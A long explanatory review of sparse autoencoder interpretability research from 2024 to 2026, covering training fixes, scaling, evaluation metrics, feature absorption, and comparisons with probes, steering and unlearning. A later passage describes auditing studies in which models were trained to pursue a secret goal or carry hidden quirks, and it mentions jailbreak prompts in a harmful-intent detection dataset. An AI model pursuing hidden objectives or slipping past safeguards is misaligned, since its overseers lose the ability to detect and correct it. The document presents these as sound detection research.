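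Google DeepMind saw no compelling reason to switch from resampling. It also tried several other tips from Anthropic's February update and adopted only one, setting the optimiser's beta1 parameter to zero. Beta1 controls how far each training step continues in the direction of earlier ones. Setting it to zero sometimes helped and never hurt, but by then Anthropic had reported that the setting no longer made a difference in its training.

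A week later, on 26 April, Anthropic published a recipe that used neither resampling nor ghost gradients and left fewer than 1% of latents dead. Previously, each latent's decoder direction had to have length 1. The new recipe let the length vary and multiplied each latent's L1 penalty by it:

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. Without the extra factor, the SAE could avoid the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long. The team considered this its most important change. It also raised λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, which presumably gives latents time to become useful before the penalty can make them permanently inactive. However, it had not tested every part of the recipe separately.

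The recipe worked poorly at the largest scale. On 21 May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported applying the recipe to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. In April, the team had reported going up to "single digit millions without issues".

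By Anthropic's update of 27 January 2025, the recipe included a small penalty on latents that don't fire. Like ghost gradients, the penalty gives these latents a training signal, but it doesn't need a second pass through the SAE.

### Why the correction was quick

Anthropic withdrew ghost gradients 58 days after announcing them. DeepMind's replication came 29 days later, so it explained the problem but didn't prompt the withdrawal. Anthropic's own team found that the method had stopped helping, and it had reason to check because it was trying to train much larger SAEs.

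The low cost of the experiments probably mattered most. Bloom said even the slow 20-hour run cost about $10. Bloom's public log, *Jbloom's workspace*, lists 28 runs, one of which finished in 1 hour 25 minutes. Testing whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in a 13-billion-parameter model takes far more computation.

Shared measures also helped, because DeepMind could use them to plot resampling and several versions of ghost gradients on the same graph. But results on the same measure were not always comparable. When a reader recalculated the statistics for two of Bloom's SAEs, the language model's loss was much worse than Bloom had reported. After several exchanges, another researcher, Logan Riggs, traced the gap to the length of the test passages. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, and they did badly on longer ones. The two sets of results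 agreed when the passages were 128 tokens long. Anthropic also found L0 unstable, because doubling the training time and halving the number of latents could lower it by 30% while barely changing the reconstruction error.

An SAE could also score better on the measures while being harder to interpret. In February, Anthropic reported trying a different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, which levels off for strongly active latents and so doesn't shrink them. SAEs trained with it did better on both L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret, and some fired on more than 10% of tokens. The team dropped it, although a tanh penalty reappeared in the January 2025 recipe.

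The effect of labelling results as provisional is harder to judge. Anthropic had asked readers to treat its updates like remarks at a lab meeting, so it could reverse one with a paragraph instead of a retraction. This made the mistake easier to admit but would not have helped anyone find it.

Anthropic left the original text of the January and February items in place and added a line at the top: "Our views on ghost grads have changed. See the March 2024 update." The line is undated and doesn't include what changed. It also refers readers of the January page to March without mentioning the February item, which disclosed the bug. Later notes are more informative. One on the January 2025 page gives both the wrong and the right formula for setting an SAE's initial weights. In another, added on 3 November 2025 to an update from ten days earlier, Anthropic thanks Lee Sharkey for pointing out related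 work the team had missed.

Those who had already adopted ghost gradients mostly had to do extra computation and debugging. DeepMind found that each training step took 50% longer, though total training time rose by less because loading data also took time. Its training runs occasionally collapsed when a supposedly dead latent fired strongly, since the exponential in ghost gradients turns a pre-activation of 10 into about 22,000. DeepMind solved this by capping the exponential at 1.

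The method was also easy to get wrong. The explainer *A note on ghost grads* warns of an error, different from Bloom's, in "a couple of independent implementations". These implementations added the SAE's constant vector to the ghost output, although the ordinary reconstruction already includes it.

Bloom's SAEs remained usable, but 17% to 20% of the latents in the first three were dead. Between 21 March and 26 April, outside groups knew that Anthropic had stopped relying on ghost gradients but had no description of what it used instead.

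## How sparse autoencoders became the standard tool in 2024

The two main studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2023 used language models with at most a few hundred million parameters. By the end of 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and anyone could download more than 2,000 others for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Three companies paid for the large training runs. Free software and research training programmes then made SAEs an easy choice for a newcomer's first project.

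Evidence that SAEs helped with practical tasks played little part in their adoption. Researchers mostly judged an SAE by how well it reconstructed activations and how few latents it needed. Several studies in 2024 found problems those scores missed.

### Three companies scale up

Bricken and colleagues' results came from a one-layer transformer and left open whether SAEs would work on a large model. On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that SAEs did work on one, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

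The best-known latent fired on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the team held the latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Another latent fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising its value made the model report an error in correct code.

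The team had interpreted these latents from the text that activated them, then predicted their effects in other contexts, so the experiments are good evidence that the directions are meaningful within the model. They don't show how much of the model's ordinary computation the latents explain. The team set the latents to values far above normal and added the SAE's reconstruction error back in while steering, so the experiments could succeed no matter how much the SAE had missed.

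Even the largest SAE missed many concepts. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the least likely to have a latent. The team estimated that representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working latents, and that finding every feature would take far more computation than training Sonnet had.

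In June, OpenAI followed with an SAE of 16 million latents for GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest latent values on each token and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the encoder gives 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the SAE keeps only 0.9 and 0.4. With TopK, researchers can choose the sparsity directly, and no penalty shrinks the values.

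Only 7% of the latents in OpenAI's largest SAE were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's. OpenAI started each latent's encoder and decoder pointing in the same direction, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the SAE's error. This loss term resembles ghost gradients, which Anthropic had abandoned in March.

Google DeepMind released its SAEs in August. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. Training them took over 20% of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations.

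| | Anthropic, May | OpenAI, June | Google DeepMind, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4, GPT-2 small | Gemma 2, in three sizes |
| Latents in the largest SAE | 34 million | 16 million | 1 million |
| Coverage of the largest language model | One middle layer | One late layer | Three layers (every layer of the two smaller models) |
| Available to outsiders | Latents to browse online | Code, GPT-2 SAEs, and GPT-4 latents to browse | All the SAEs |

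### Free SAEs, free software and new researchers

Gemma Scope had the smallest dictionaries of the three, but it probably helped outside research the most, because it was free and few academics could afford to train a comparable set. Within about two months, two outside groups had used it for large studies. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested hundreds of SAEs, and *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) analysed 329, including some from a similar release for Meta's Llama 3.1. Both studies found serious faults in SAEs, so the release helped critics of the method as well as its supporters.

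Researchers could do most of the practical work with three free tools. TransformerLens, a code library that Neel Nanda started, lets researchers read and change the activations inside open models. SAELens, by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges and David Chanin, trains and loads SAEs. Neuronpedia, a website by Johnny Lin and Bloom, shows the text that most strongly activates each latent, so a student can examine a latent in a browser before writing code. Google DeepMind put its Gemma Scope demonstration on the site.

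Many of the people working on SAEs came through training programmes. Chanin's study came from one of these, LASR Labs. Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange compared SAEs with hand-built dictionaries under Nanda's guidance in MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs had also come from a training programme.

The method also spread beyond language model activations to embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts. By August, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had applied TopK SAEs to embeddings of astronomy and computer science abstracts, only two months after OpenAI published its version of TopK.

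### Better scores, similar latents

In 2024, researchers usually judged SAEs by L0 (active latents per token), loss recovered and some score for how interpretable the latents were. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledged that their training objective was only a proxy for interpretability, and Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledged that the field had no consensus on a reliable measure.

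Gao and colleagues showed that loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is. Their largest SAE scored 98.2%, but when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computation. As in Anthropic's 2023 article, a score of zero corresponds to the model's loss with the activations deleted. Deleting the residual stream does far more damage than deleting one MLP layer, so the same increase in loss gives a higher score. If a model's loss is normally 2 nats and rises to 12 after the deletion, an SAE that raises the loss to 2.2 recovers 98% of the difference, yet the model typically gives the correct token 18% less probability than before.

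A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues give the example of an infinitely large dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation, which would need only one latent at a time.

They proposed four further tests, whose results didn't always agree. For example, letting more latents fire per token made each latent's effects on the output more concentrated, which they considered a good sign, but made it harder to use simple text patterns to describe what activated the latent. They also reported that many of the activations they sampled at random, especially from GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

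The Gated SAE, a Google DeepMind design from 2024, is a good example of a new architecture that did much better on the usual scores. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to stop the L1 penalty from shrinking latent values. A Gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent:

f = m if g > 0, and 0 otherwise

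Here, g determines whether the latent fires, and m, which is never negative, sets its strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to g, so it no longer pulls m below the feature's true strength.

In language models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary ones for a similar quality of reconstruction. Gated SAEs took up to 50% more computation per training step, so the team made the comparison fair by giving the ordinary SAEs dictionaries that were 50% larger.

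The team and their colleagues then rated 342 latents as interpretable (2 points), possibly interpretable (1) or not (0), without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The team concluded that the two kinds were similarly interpretable. Gated SAEs did much better on the usual scores and conveniently left half as many latents to read, but each latent was little or no easier to understand.

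Later work questioned whether a lower L0 was desirable. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE with too few active latents mixes features that tend to occur together, and most commonly used SAEs have too few. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs tested on synthetic data explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features.

### A comparison with hand-built dictionaries

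Researchers can work around the lack of known features by picking a task they already understand. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and earlier work had identified the attention heads responsible. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used labelled sentences to build a dictionary for this task.

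The vector for "the recipient is Mary" was the average activation over sentences where Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences. Subtracting this vector and adding the one for another name should change the model's answer to the other name. The team then tested whether removing one SAE latent and adding another would make the same change.

In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, the SAEs controlled the model less well than the hand-built dictionary. But the team hadn't tried hard to find good SAEs, and soon corrected this itself. On 5 June, Makelov (2024) reported in *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* that better-tuned SAEs came close to the hand-built dictionary and that Gated SAEs consistently beat ordinary ones. Two weeks later, Makelov added that TopK SAEs did even better in most cases. The version ICLR published in 2025 includes the newer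 designs.

This is some of the better evidence that the usual scores were meaningful. SAEs that scored better on sparsity and loss recovered also tended to make better edits, and an SAE with random, untrained decoder directions did much worse. However, the successful SAEs had trained only on sentences of this one type. Ordinary SAEs did worse when trained on general web text, the kind of data a general-purpose set like Gemma Scope needs, than when trained on the task.

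### What the reconstructions leave out

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct might be harmless noise or something the model needs. In February 2024, Anders argued in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* for running standard benchmarks on models with reconstructed activations to find out which abilities suffered. A reader spotted a bug in one of the figures, and Anders fixed it.

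On 29 March, Wes Gurnee, posting as "wesg", reported a more alarming result in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024). Replacing GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions changed its predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing them with random points equally far from the originals. SAEs seemed to be losing the information that mattered most. Gurnee didn't know why and asked others to replicate the result.

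Random points turned out to be a poor baseline, though the numbers were correct. Stefan Heimersheim's interim report on activation plateaus, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that small changes to GPT-2's activations barely affect its output, and that a change in a random direction has to be larger to affect the output than a change towards another real activation. Random changes are therefore unusually harmless, and almost any meaningful error would have looked bad in comparison. By October, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) had used an improved baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* and no longer found the SAE errors unusually harmful.

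That removed the apparent pathology but not the error. In September, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) had reported that artificial activations built from SAE latents lacked the plateaus that surround real ones, even when their statistics were made more realistic. Real activations evidently have some structure that a list of active latents doesn't capture.

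Engels and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activation, so the error was not purely random noise. The share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests it contained features that a larger SAE would learn. In the middle layers that the team studied most closely, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size across a wide range of dictionary sizes at a fixed L0. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will never reconstruct the activations fully. Recalculating the best latent values for each activation barely reduced the unpredictable part, while using information from SAEs on earlier parts of the model reduced it more.

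### Feature absorption

Templeton and colleagues checked whether a concept was present when its latent fired, but found it much harder to check whether the latent fired whenever the concept was present. Chanin and colleagues tested this second condition using spelling, where the right answer is always known.

Latent 6510 in a Gemma Scope SAE appeared to represent "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell "short". Latent 1085 fired on "short" instead. Its direction included only a small component of "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally would, so it supplied a similar amount of spelling information. Ablating latent 1085 made the model worse at naming the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the spelling component from the latent's direction, ablating it had no significant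 effect.

The team called this feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty causes it. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each present at strength 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each has a total latent activity of 2. An SAE with a single latent halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activation perfectly with an activity of √2, or about 1.41, which reduces the penalty by 29%. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use the combined latent every time the word appears and use the "starts with S" latent only for other words.

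A toy model with four features confirmed the explanation. An SAE recovered all four perfectly when they appeared independently. When one feature appeared only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one without affecting the other two.

Absorption occurred in every SAE the team tested, including ordinary and TopK SAEs trained on models from other companies. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes its place. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption, so an SAE could improve on the usual scores while its latents became less reliable. This matters for safety because a latent that seems to detect deception might miss arbitrary cases without any sign of a problem.

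Chanin and co-author Joseph Bloom both helped build SAELens, so these critics were hardly hostile to SAEs. They hoped for designs that would account for the hierarchy between general and specific features. The best-known attempt, the Matryoshka SAE, appeared at the end of 2024.

A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together. The first group of latents has to reconstruct each activation alone, the first and second groups have to reconstruct it together, and so on. If "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is in a later one, the first group has to reconstruct activations without the "short" latent, so "starts with S" has to fire on "short" as well. The nesting reduces absorption but makes reconstruction slightly worse, so a Matryoshka SAE can look worse on the scores that researchers had used for most of the year. SAEBench, a set of tests that also came out in 2024, measures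 absorption separately.

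## Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines and random controls, 2025 to 2026

In 2024, researchers mostly compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with other SAEs, which could show which design was better but not whether any of them was worth using. From January 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, such as recognising harmful requests or steering what a model writes about, and the SAEs usually did worse. Other groups replaced the trained language model or part of the trained SAE with random numbers. If an SAE's scores barely change after this replacement, they can't be good evidence that it has found the model's own features.

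### Probes on 113 datasets

A linear probe uses thousands of dimensions, so when its training examples are few or badly labelled, it can easily learn a direction that fits them by accident. If SAE latents match concepts the model uses, a probe limited to a few latents should make this mistake less often. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with questions such as whether an athlete plays basketball and whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page.

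The team ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and recorded its activations at the last token. To build the SAE probes, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, then trained a logistic regression, a type of linear probe, on those latents alone. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, which is 0.5 for guessing.

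With so many SAEs and datasets, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some dataset by luck. To guard against this, the team tried every baseline, chose the one that did best on validation data, and measured it on fresh test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the options and checked whether the test score rose.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This was no surprise, since an SAE loses some information and a probe with enough examples doesn't need the help. The team then made the task harder in four ways:

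| Difficulty | Set-up | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples are "yes" | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Unfamiliar test data | Eight datasets with translated or altered texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

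In one of the eight altered datasets, the task was to say whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 on the original English texts but 0.64 after the team translated them into French, because it fired on the English phrase and not the French one. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent had worked across languages, but evidently not every latent does.

The team also compared eight SAE designs, from the original 2023 version to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024. The designs had improved on the usual scores over that period, but newer ones did only slightly better as probes, and the trend was not statistically significant.

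### Promising results that disappeared

A few months before the paper, Kantamneni and Engels had posted a more positive account of the project on a forum. They had hoped that SAEs would perform better, but they said their promising results kept disappearing once they worked equally hard on the baselines.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Its probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues initially used only its value at the last token. When they switched to Anthropic's method on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

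But the baseline still used only the last token. When the team built one that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. Anthropic's baseline had also used the whole text, by taking the maximum of each activation dimension across tokens. This works poorly because a single dimension usually has no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that this explains Anthropic's result, or that its one dataset happened to suit SAEs, but they couldn't check without the data.

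Something similar happened when the team used latents to inspect the datasets. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent fired on many sentences that looked ungrammatical but were labelled "grammatical". A majority vote of three large language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. The team later found that logistic regression flagged the same kind of sentence. In another dataset, a latent that seemed to recognise AI-written text was firing on full stops, because the AI texts usually ended with one and the human texts often ended with a space. The team made the same discovery with logistic regression by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most.

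SAEs kept some advantages here. The SAE route was much quicker because Neuronpedia already had descriptions of the latents. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent agreed with the three models considerably more often than logistic regression did. A probe gives only one direction, so it might hide the second or third most important misleading cue, while an SAE would list that cue separately.

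The more positive version seems to have stayed in circulation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team summarized the project in March 2025, and their summary still says that SAE probes have an advantage when many labels are wrong and possibly when examples are scarce. The paper reports no meaningful average gain at any level of label noise or data scarcity.

Forum readers objected that even a perfect SAE might lose to the baselines in this test. Suppose an SAE captured every concept Gemma uses, but "front-page headline" was not one of them. A linear probe could still approximate it by combining hundreds of weak clues, but a probe limited to 16 latents could not. Readers also pointed out that the team had tested only one layer, the one where the baselines did best. The team partly concedes the first point, acknowledging that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.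 The results are therefore much better evidence about whether SAEs are useful for classification than about whether their latents match the model's true features.

### Detecting harmful intent

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, from March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using SAEs to detect whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful, a task with an obvious practical use. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and used different jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards).

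Some prompts only looked harmful. In training, for example, the user might quote a dangerous request and ask how many words it contained, while in the test the user might ask the model to repeat the request in capital letters. A probe that had only learned to spot alarming words would misclassify these prompts.

An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 1.0 in training and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. A probe with about 20 latents fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected a probe with only a few latents to generalise better because it would ignore misleading details.

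The SAEs had been trained on ordinary text, so they may have lacked latents for concepts that matter in conversations. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap. Part of the gap came from information lost in the SAE's reconstructions. A linear probe trained on the reconstructions scored just 0.001 lower than one trained on the original activations when both were tested on their training prompts, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts.

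Smith and colleagues couldn't say what accounted for the rest. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The SAE may also represent misleading cues as neatly as relevant ones, so limiting a probe to a few latents wouldn't necessarily favor the right ones. The team was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

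The baseline scored above 0.999 in this experiment, which left SAEs almost no room to do better. The SAEs also helped the baseline, a linear probe, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version, an SAE latent for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental cues before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would probably have learned them. Even so, there is little reason to use an SAE for this job when a simple method works almost perfectly.

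The result contributed to the team's decision to make SAE research a lower priority. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and the 113-dataset study, so the two are not fully independent, but other groups found similar results. According to Smith and colleagues, Apollo Research compared the two kinds of probe at detecting deceptive behaviour, and linear probes did better there too.

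### Steering

Besides detecting a concept, researchers can use an SAE to steer a model into writing about it. They add the direction of the concept's latent to the model's activations as it writes, much as Anthropic did with its Golden Gate Bridge latent. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared this method with others on 500 concepts in each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models.

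The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so an SAE supposedly had a latent for each one. For methods that need labelled data, a language model wrote 144 training examples per concept. Another model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

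| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
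| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat SAEs at both tasks. It takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and uses the result as a direction.

Bad descriptions seem to account for most of the SAE's low detection score, which rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the team chose each latent using labelled examples instead of its description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to be about particular words and miss more abstract concepts. But 0.917 is hardly better than the 0.914 for a classifier that only counts words, and choosing latents this way did not improve steering. Linear probes also detected concepts very well but steered even worse than SAEs, so a direction can be good for detecting a concept without being good for steering a model towards it.

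The main reply came sixteen months later, when Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that poor labels had hurt SAE performance. They relabelled the latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. A latent that fires often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others is labelled "baseball". After discarding rare tags and latents that seemed to have little influence on the output, they kept the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, the average steering score came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, but prompting still did better.

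This shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well and that their labels can be right, but not that SAEs would match the other methods on AxBench. Wu and colleagues tested every method on 500 given concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen picked the 50 most promising latents from a dictionary of 131,000 and tested whatever concepts those represented. The latents they picked steered better than random ones even with the old Neuronpedia labels, so selection accounts for part of the gain.

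The LoRA score also comes from AxBench's concepts, not the new ones. Prompting scored higher on the new labels, which were simpler, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, believing that AxBench had used one strength throughout, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept.

Their complaint about prompting is fairer, because developers train chat models to follow instructions, so asking for baseball is bound to work well. In any case, Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for products, since they regard it as "controlled damage" to the model. They see it mainly as a way to check whether a latent's label is correct.

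SAEs have done better in a few narrower tests. Xie (2025) reported in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* that steering with one reasoning-related latent beat difference-in-means on mathematics problems and matched it on an instruction-following test. Steering at constant strength often made the model repeat single words, so Xie let the strength decay from token to token. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that, when labelled data were scarce, removing latents was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a compact notation for text patterns). Smith and colleagues consider that task somewhat contrived, because "is a regular expression" is the kind of simple concept an SAE learns easily.

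### Unlearning

SAEs looked like a natural tool for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, because a researcher could in principle find the latents for a topic and switch them off. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They looked for latents that fired often on hazardous biology texts and rarely on harmless ones. Whenever one of these latents fired, they set it to a negative value, which pushes the activations away from the concept instead of just removing it.

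The usual test for such work is WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A good method makes the model fail these questions without harming its other abilities. Farrell and colleagues compared their method with many versions of RMU, a technique that fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text, and RMU generally performed better.

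A few months later, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) changed the rule for setting the latents and reported that the new version retained harmless knowledge better than both the original SAE method and RMU. So the 2024 loss was due at least partly to how Farrell and colleagues had set the latents. SAEBench, the set of SAE tests from 2024, now includes the unlearning experiment, so researchers can test whether later SAEs do better.

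### When nobody has labels yet

All these tasks begin with a concept that someone has already named. A researcher who can collect 144 examples of harmful requests can train a probe, and there is no obvious reason why an SAE, which is trained without the labels, should beat it. But nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues made this argument in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

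The same group had some of the best evidence for it in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). They trained SAEs on vectors that summarise whole texts, then picked out the latents that best predicted some outcome, such as which headlines attract clicks. A language model described each latent, and each description became a hypothesis to test on new texts. On real datasets, this produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods and took far less computation than recent methods based on language models. The latents don't have to match anything the model uses internally for this purpose, because each hypothesis has to succeed on new data.

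Smith and colleagues' question-mark latent is a smaller example of the same thing. They doubt they would have found the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand. They also point out that the SAE needn't come from the model under study, since the aim is to inspect the data. A Gemma 2 SAE can screen a dataset intended for a much larger model.

Auditing a model for hidden behaviour matters more for safety, and the evidence that SAEs help with it is mixed. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers and collaborators published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to pursue a secret goal and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, but also searching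 the training data and questioning the model, so the exercise doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026) reported a less favourable result. The researchers trained known quirks into small models and tested whether various interpretability methods would reveal them. With Gemma 3 1B, they took either the 150 most active SAE latents or the 150 whose activity had risen most compared with the original model, and had a language model judge whether the latents' descriptions were related to the quirk. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, which is the realistic situation for an auditor, background noise left little real signal. The team left SAEs out of its main results. The test covered one layer of a very small model, but an auditor who doesn't know what to look for would face the same noise without a judge that already knew the quirk.

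*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used SAE latents without needing descriptions of them. It counted how many more latents fired on text with random typing errors than on normal text, and treated the increase as a sign that the input was unfamiliar to the model. A natural baseline would be the model's own loss, which also rises on badly misspelt text and needs no SAE.

### SAEs on random transformers

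Even where an SAE is useful, its latents may reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. Anthropic had raised this problem in 2023 with an experiment on a one-layer model with shuffled weights, but only in an appendix. In January 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues reported a broader version of the problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the latents were about as easy to describe as those from trained transformers. Other common measures of SAE quality were also broadly similar.

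A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, but it still turns each token into a distinct vector, and its later computation usually comes nowhere near erasing the differences between them. An SAE can therefore learn latents for single words, like those from Anthropic's shuffled model, and descriptions of these latents can score highly because of the text alone.

The trained model's latents could still represent more than the random model's do, despite this experiment. Two dictionaries can have the same average score even if one has latents for bugs in code and the other only has latents for individual words. Anthropic's other automated test, which looked at the tokens a latent made more likely, had distinguished the trained model from the shuffled one. That makes sense, because a random model hasn't learned which words tend to follow others.

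Heap and colleagues later narrowed their conclusion. ICLR published the work in 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and the new abstract reports similar scores for trained and random models "in many settings", across a wide range of Pythia models and several ways of randomising them. The new title locates the problem in the scores, while the original could suggest that SAEs find meaning in noise.

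Averaging description scores across latents can also mislead, as Smith and colleagues show with an absurd hypothetical SAE. Nearly all of its latents respond to particular pairs of words, while the few others fire constantly and do all the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent even though those few latents would be uninterpretable. They recommend weighting each latent by how often it fires.

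### Same data, different latents

If SAEs recovered a fixed list of the model's features, two training runs on the same activations should learn much the same dictionary, even from different random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). For an SAE with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents were shared between runs. SAEs with the original ReLU design were more consistent across runs than TopK SAEs.

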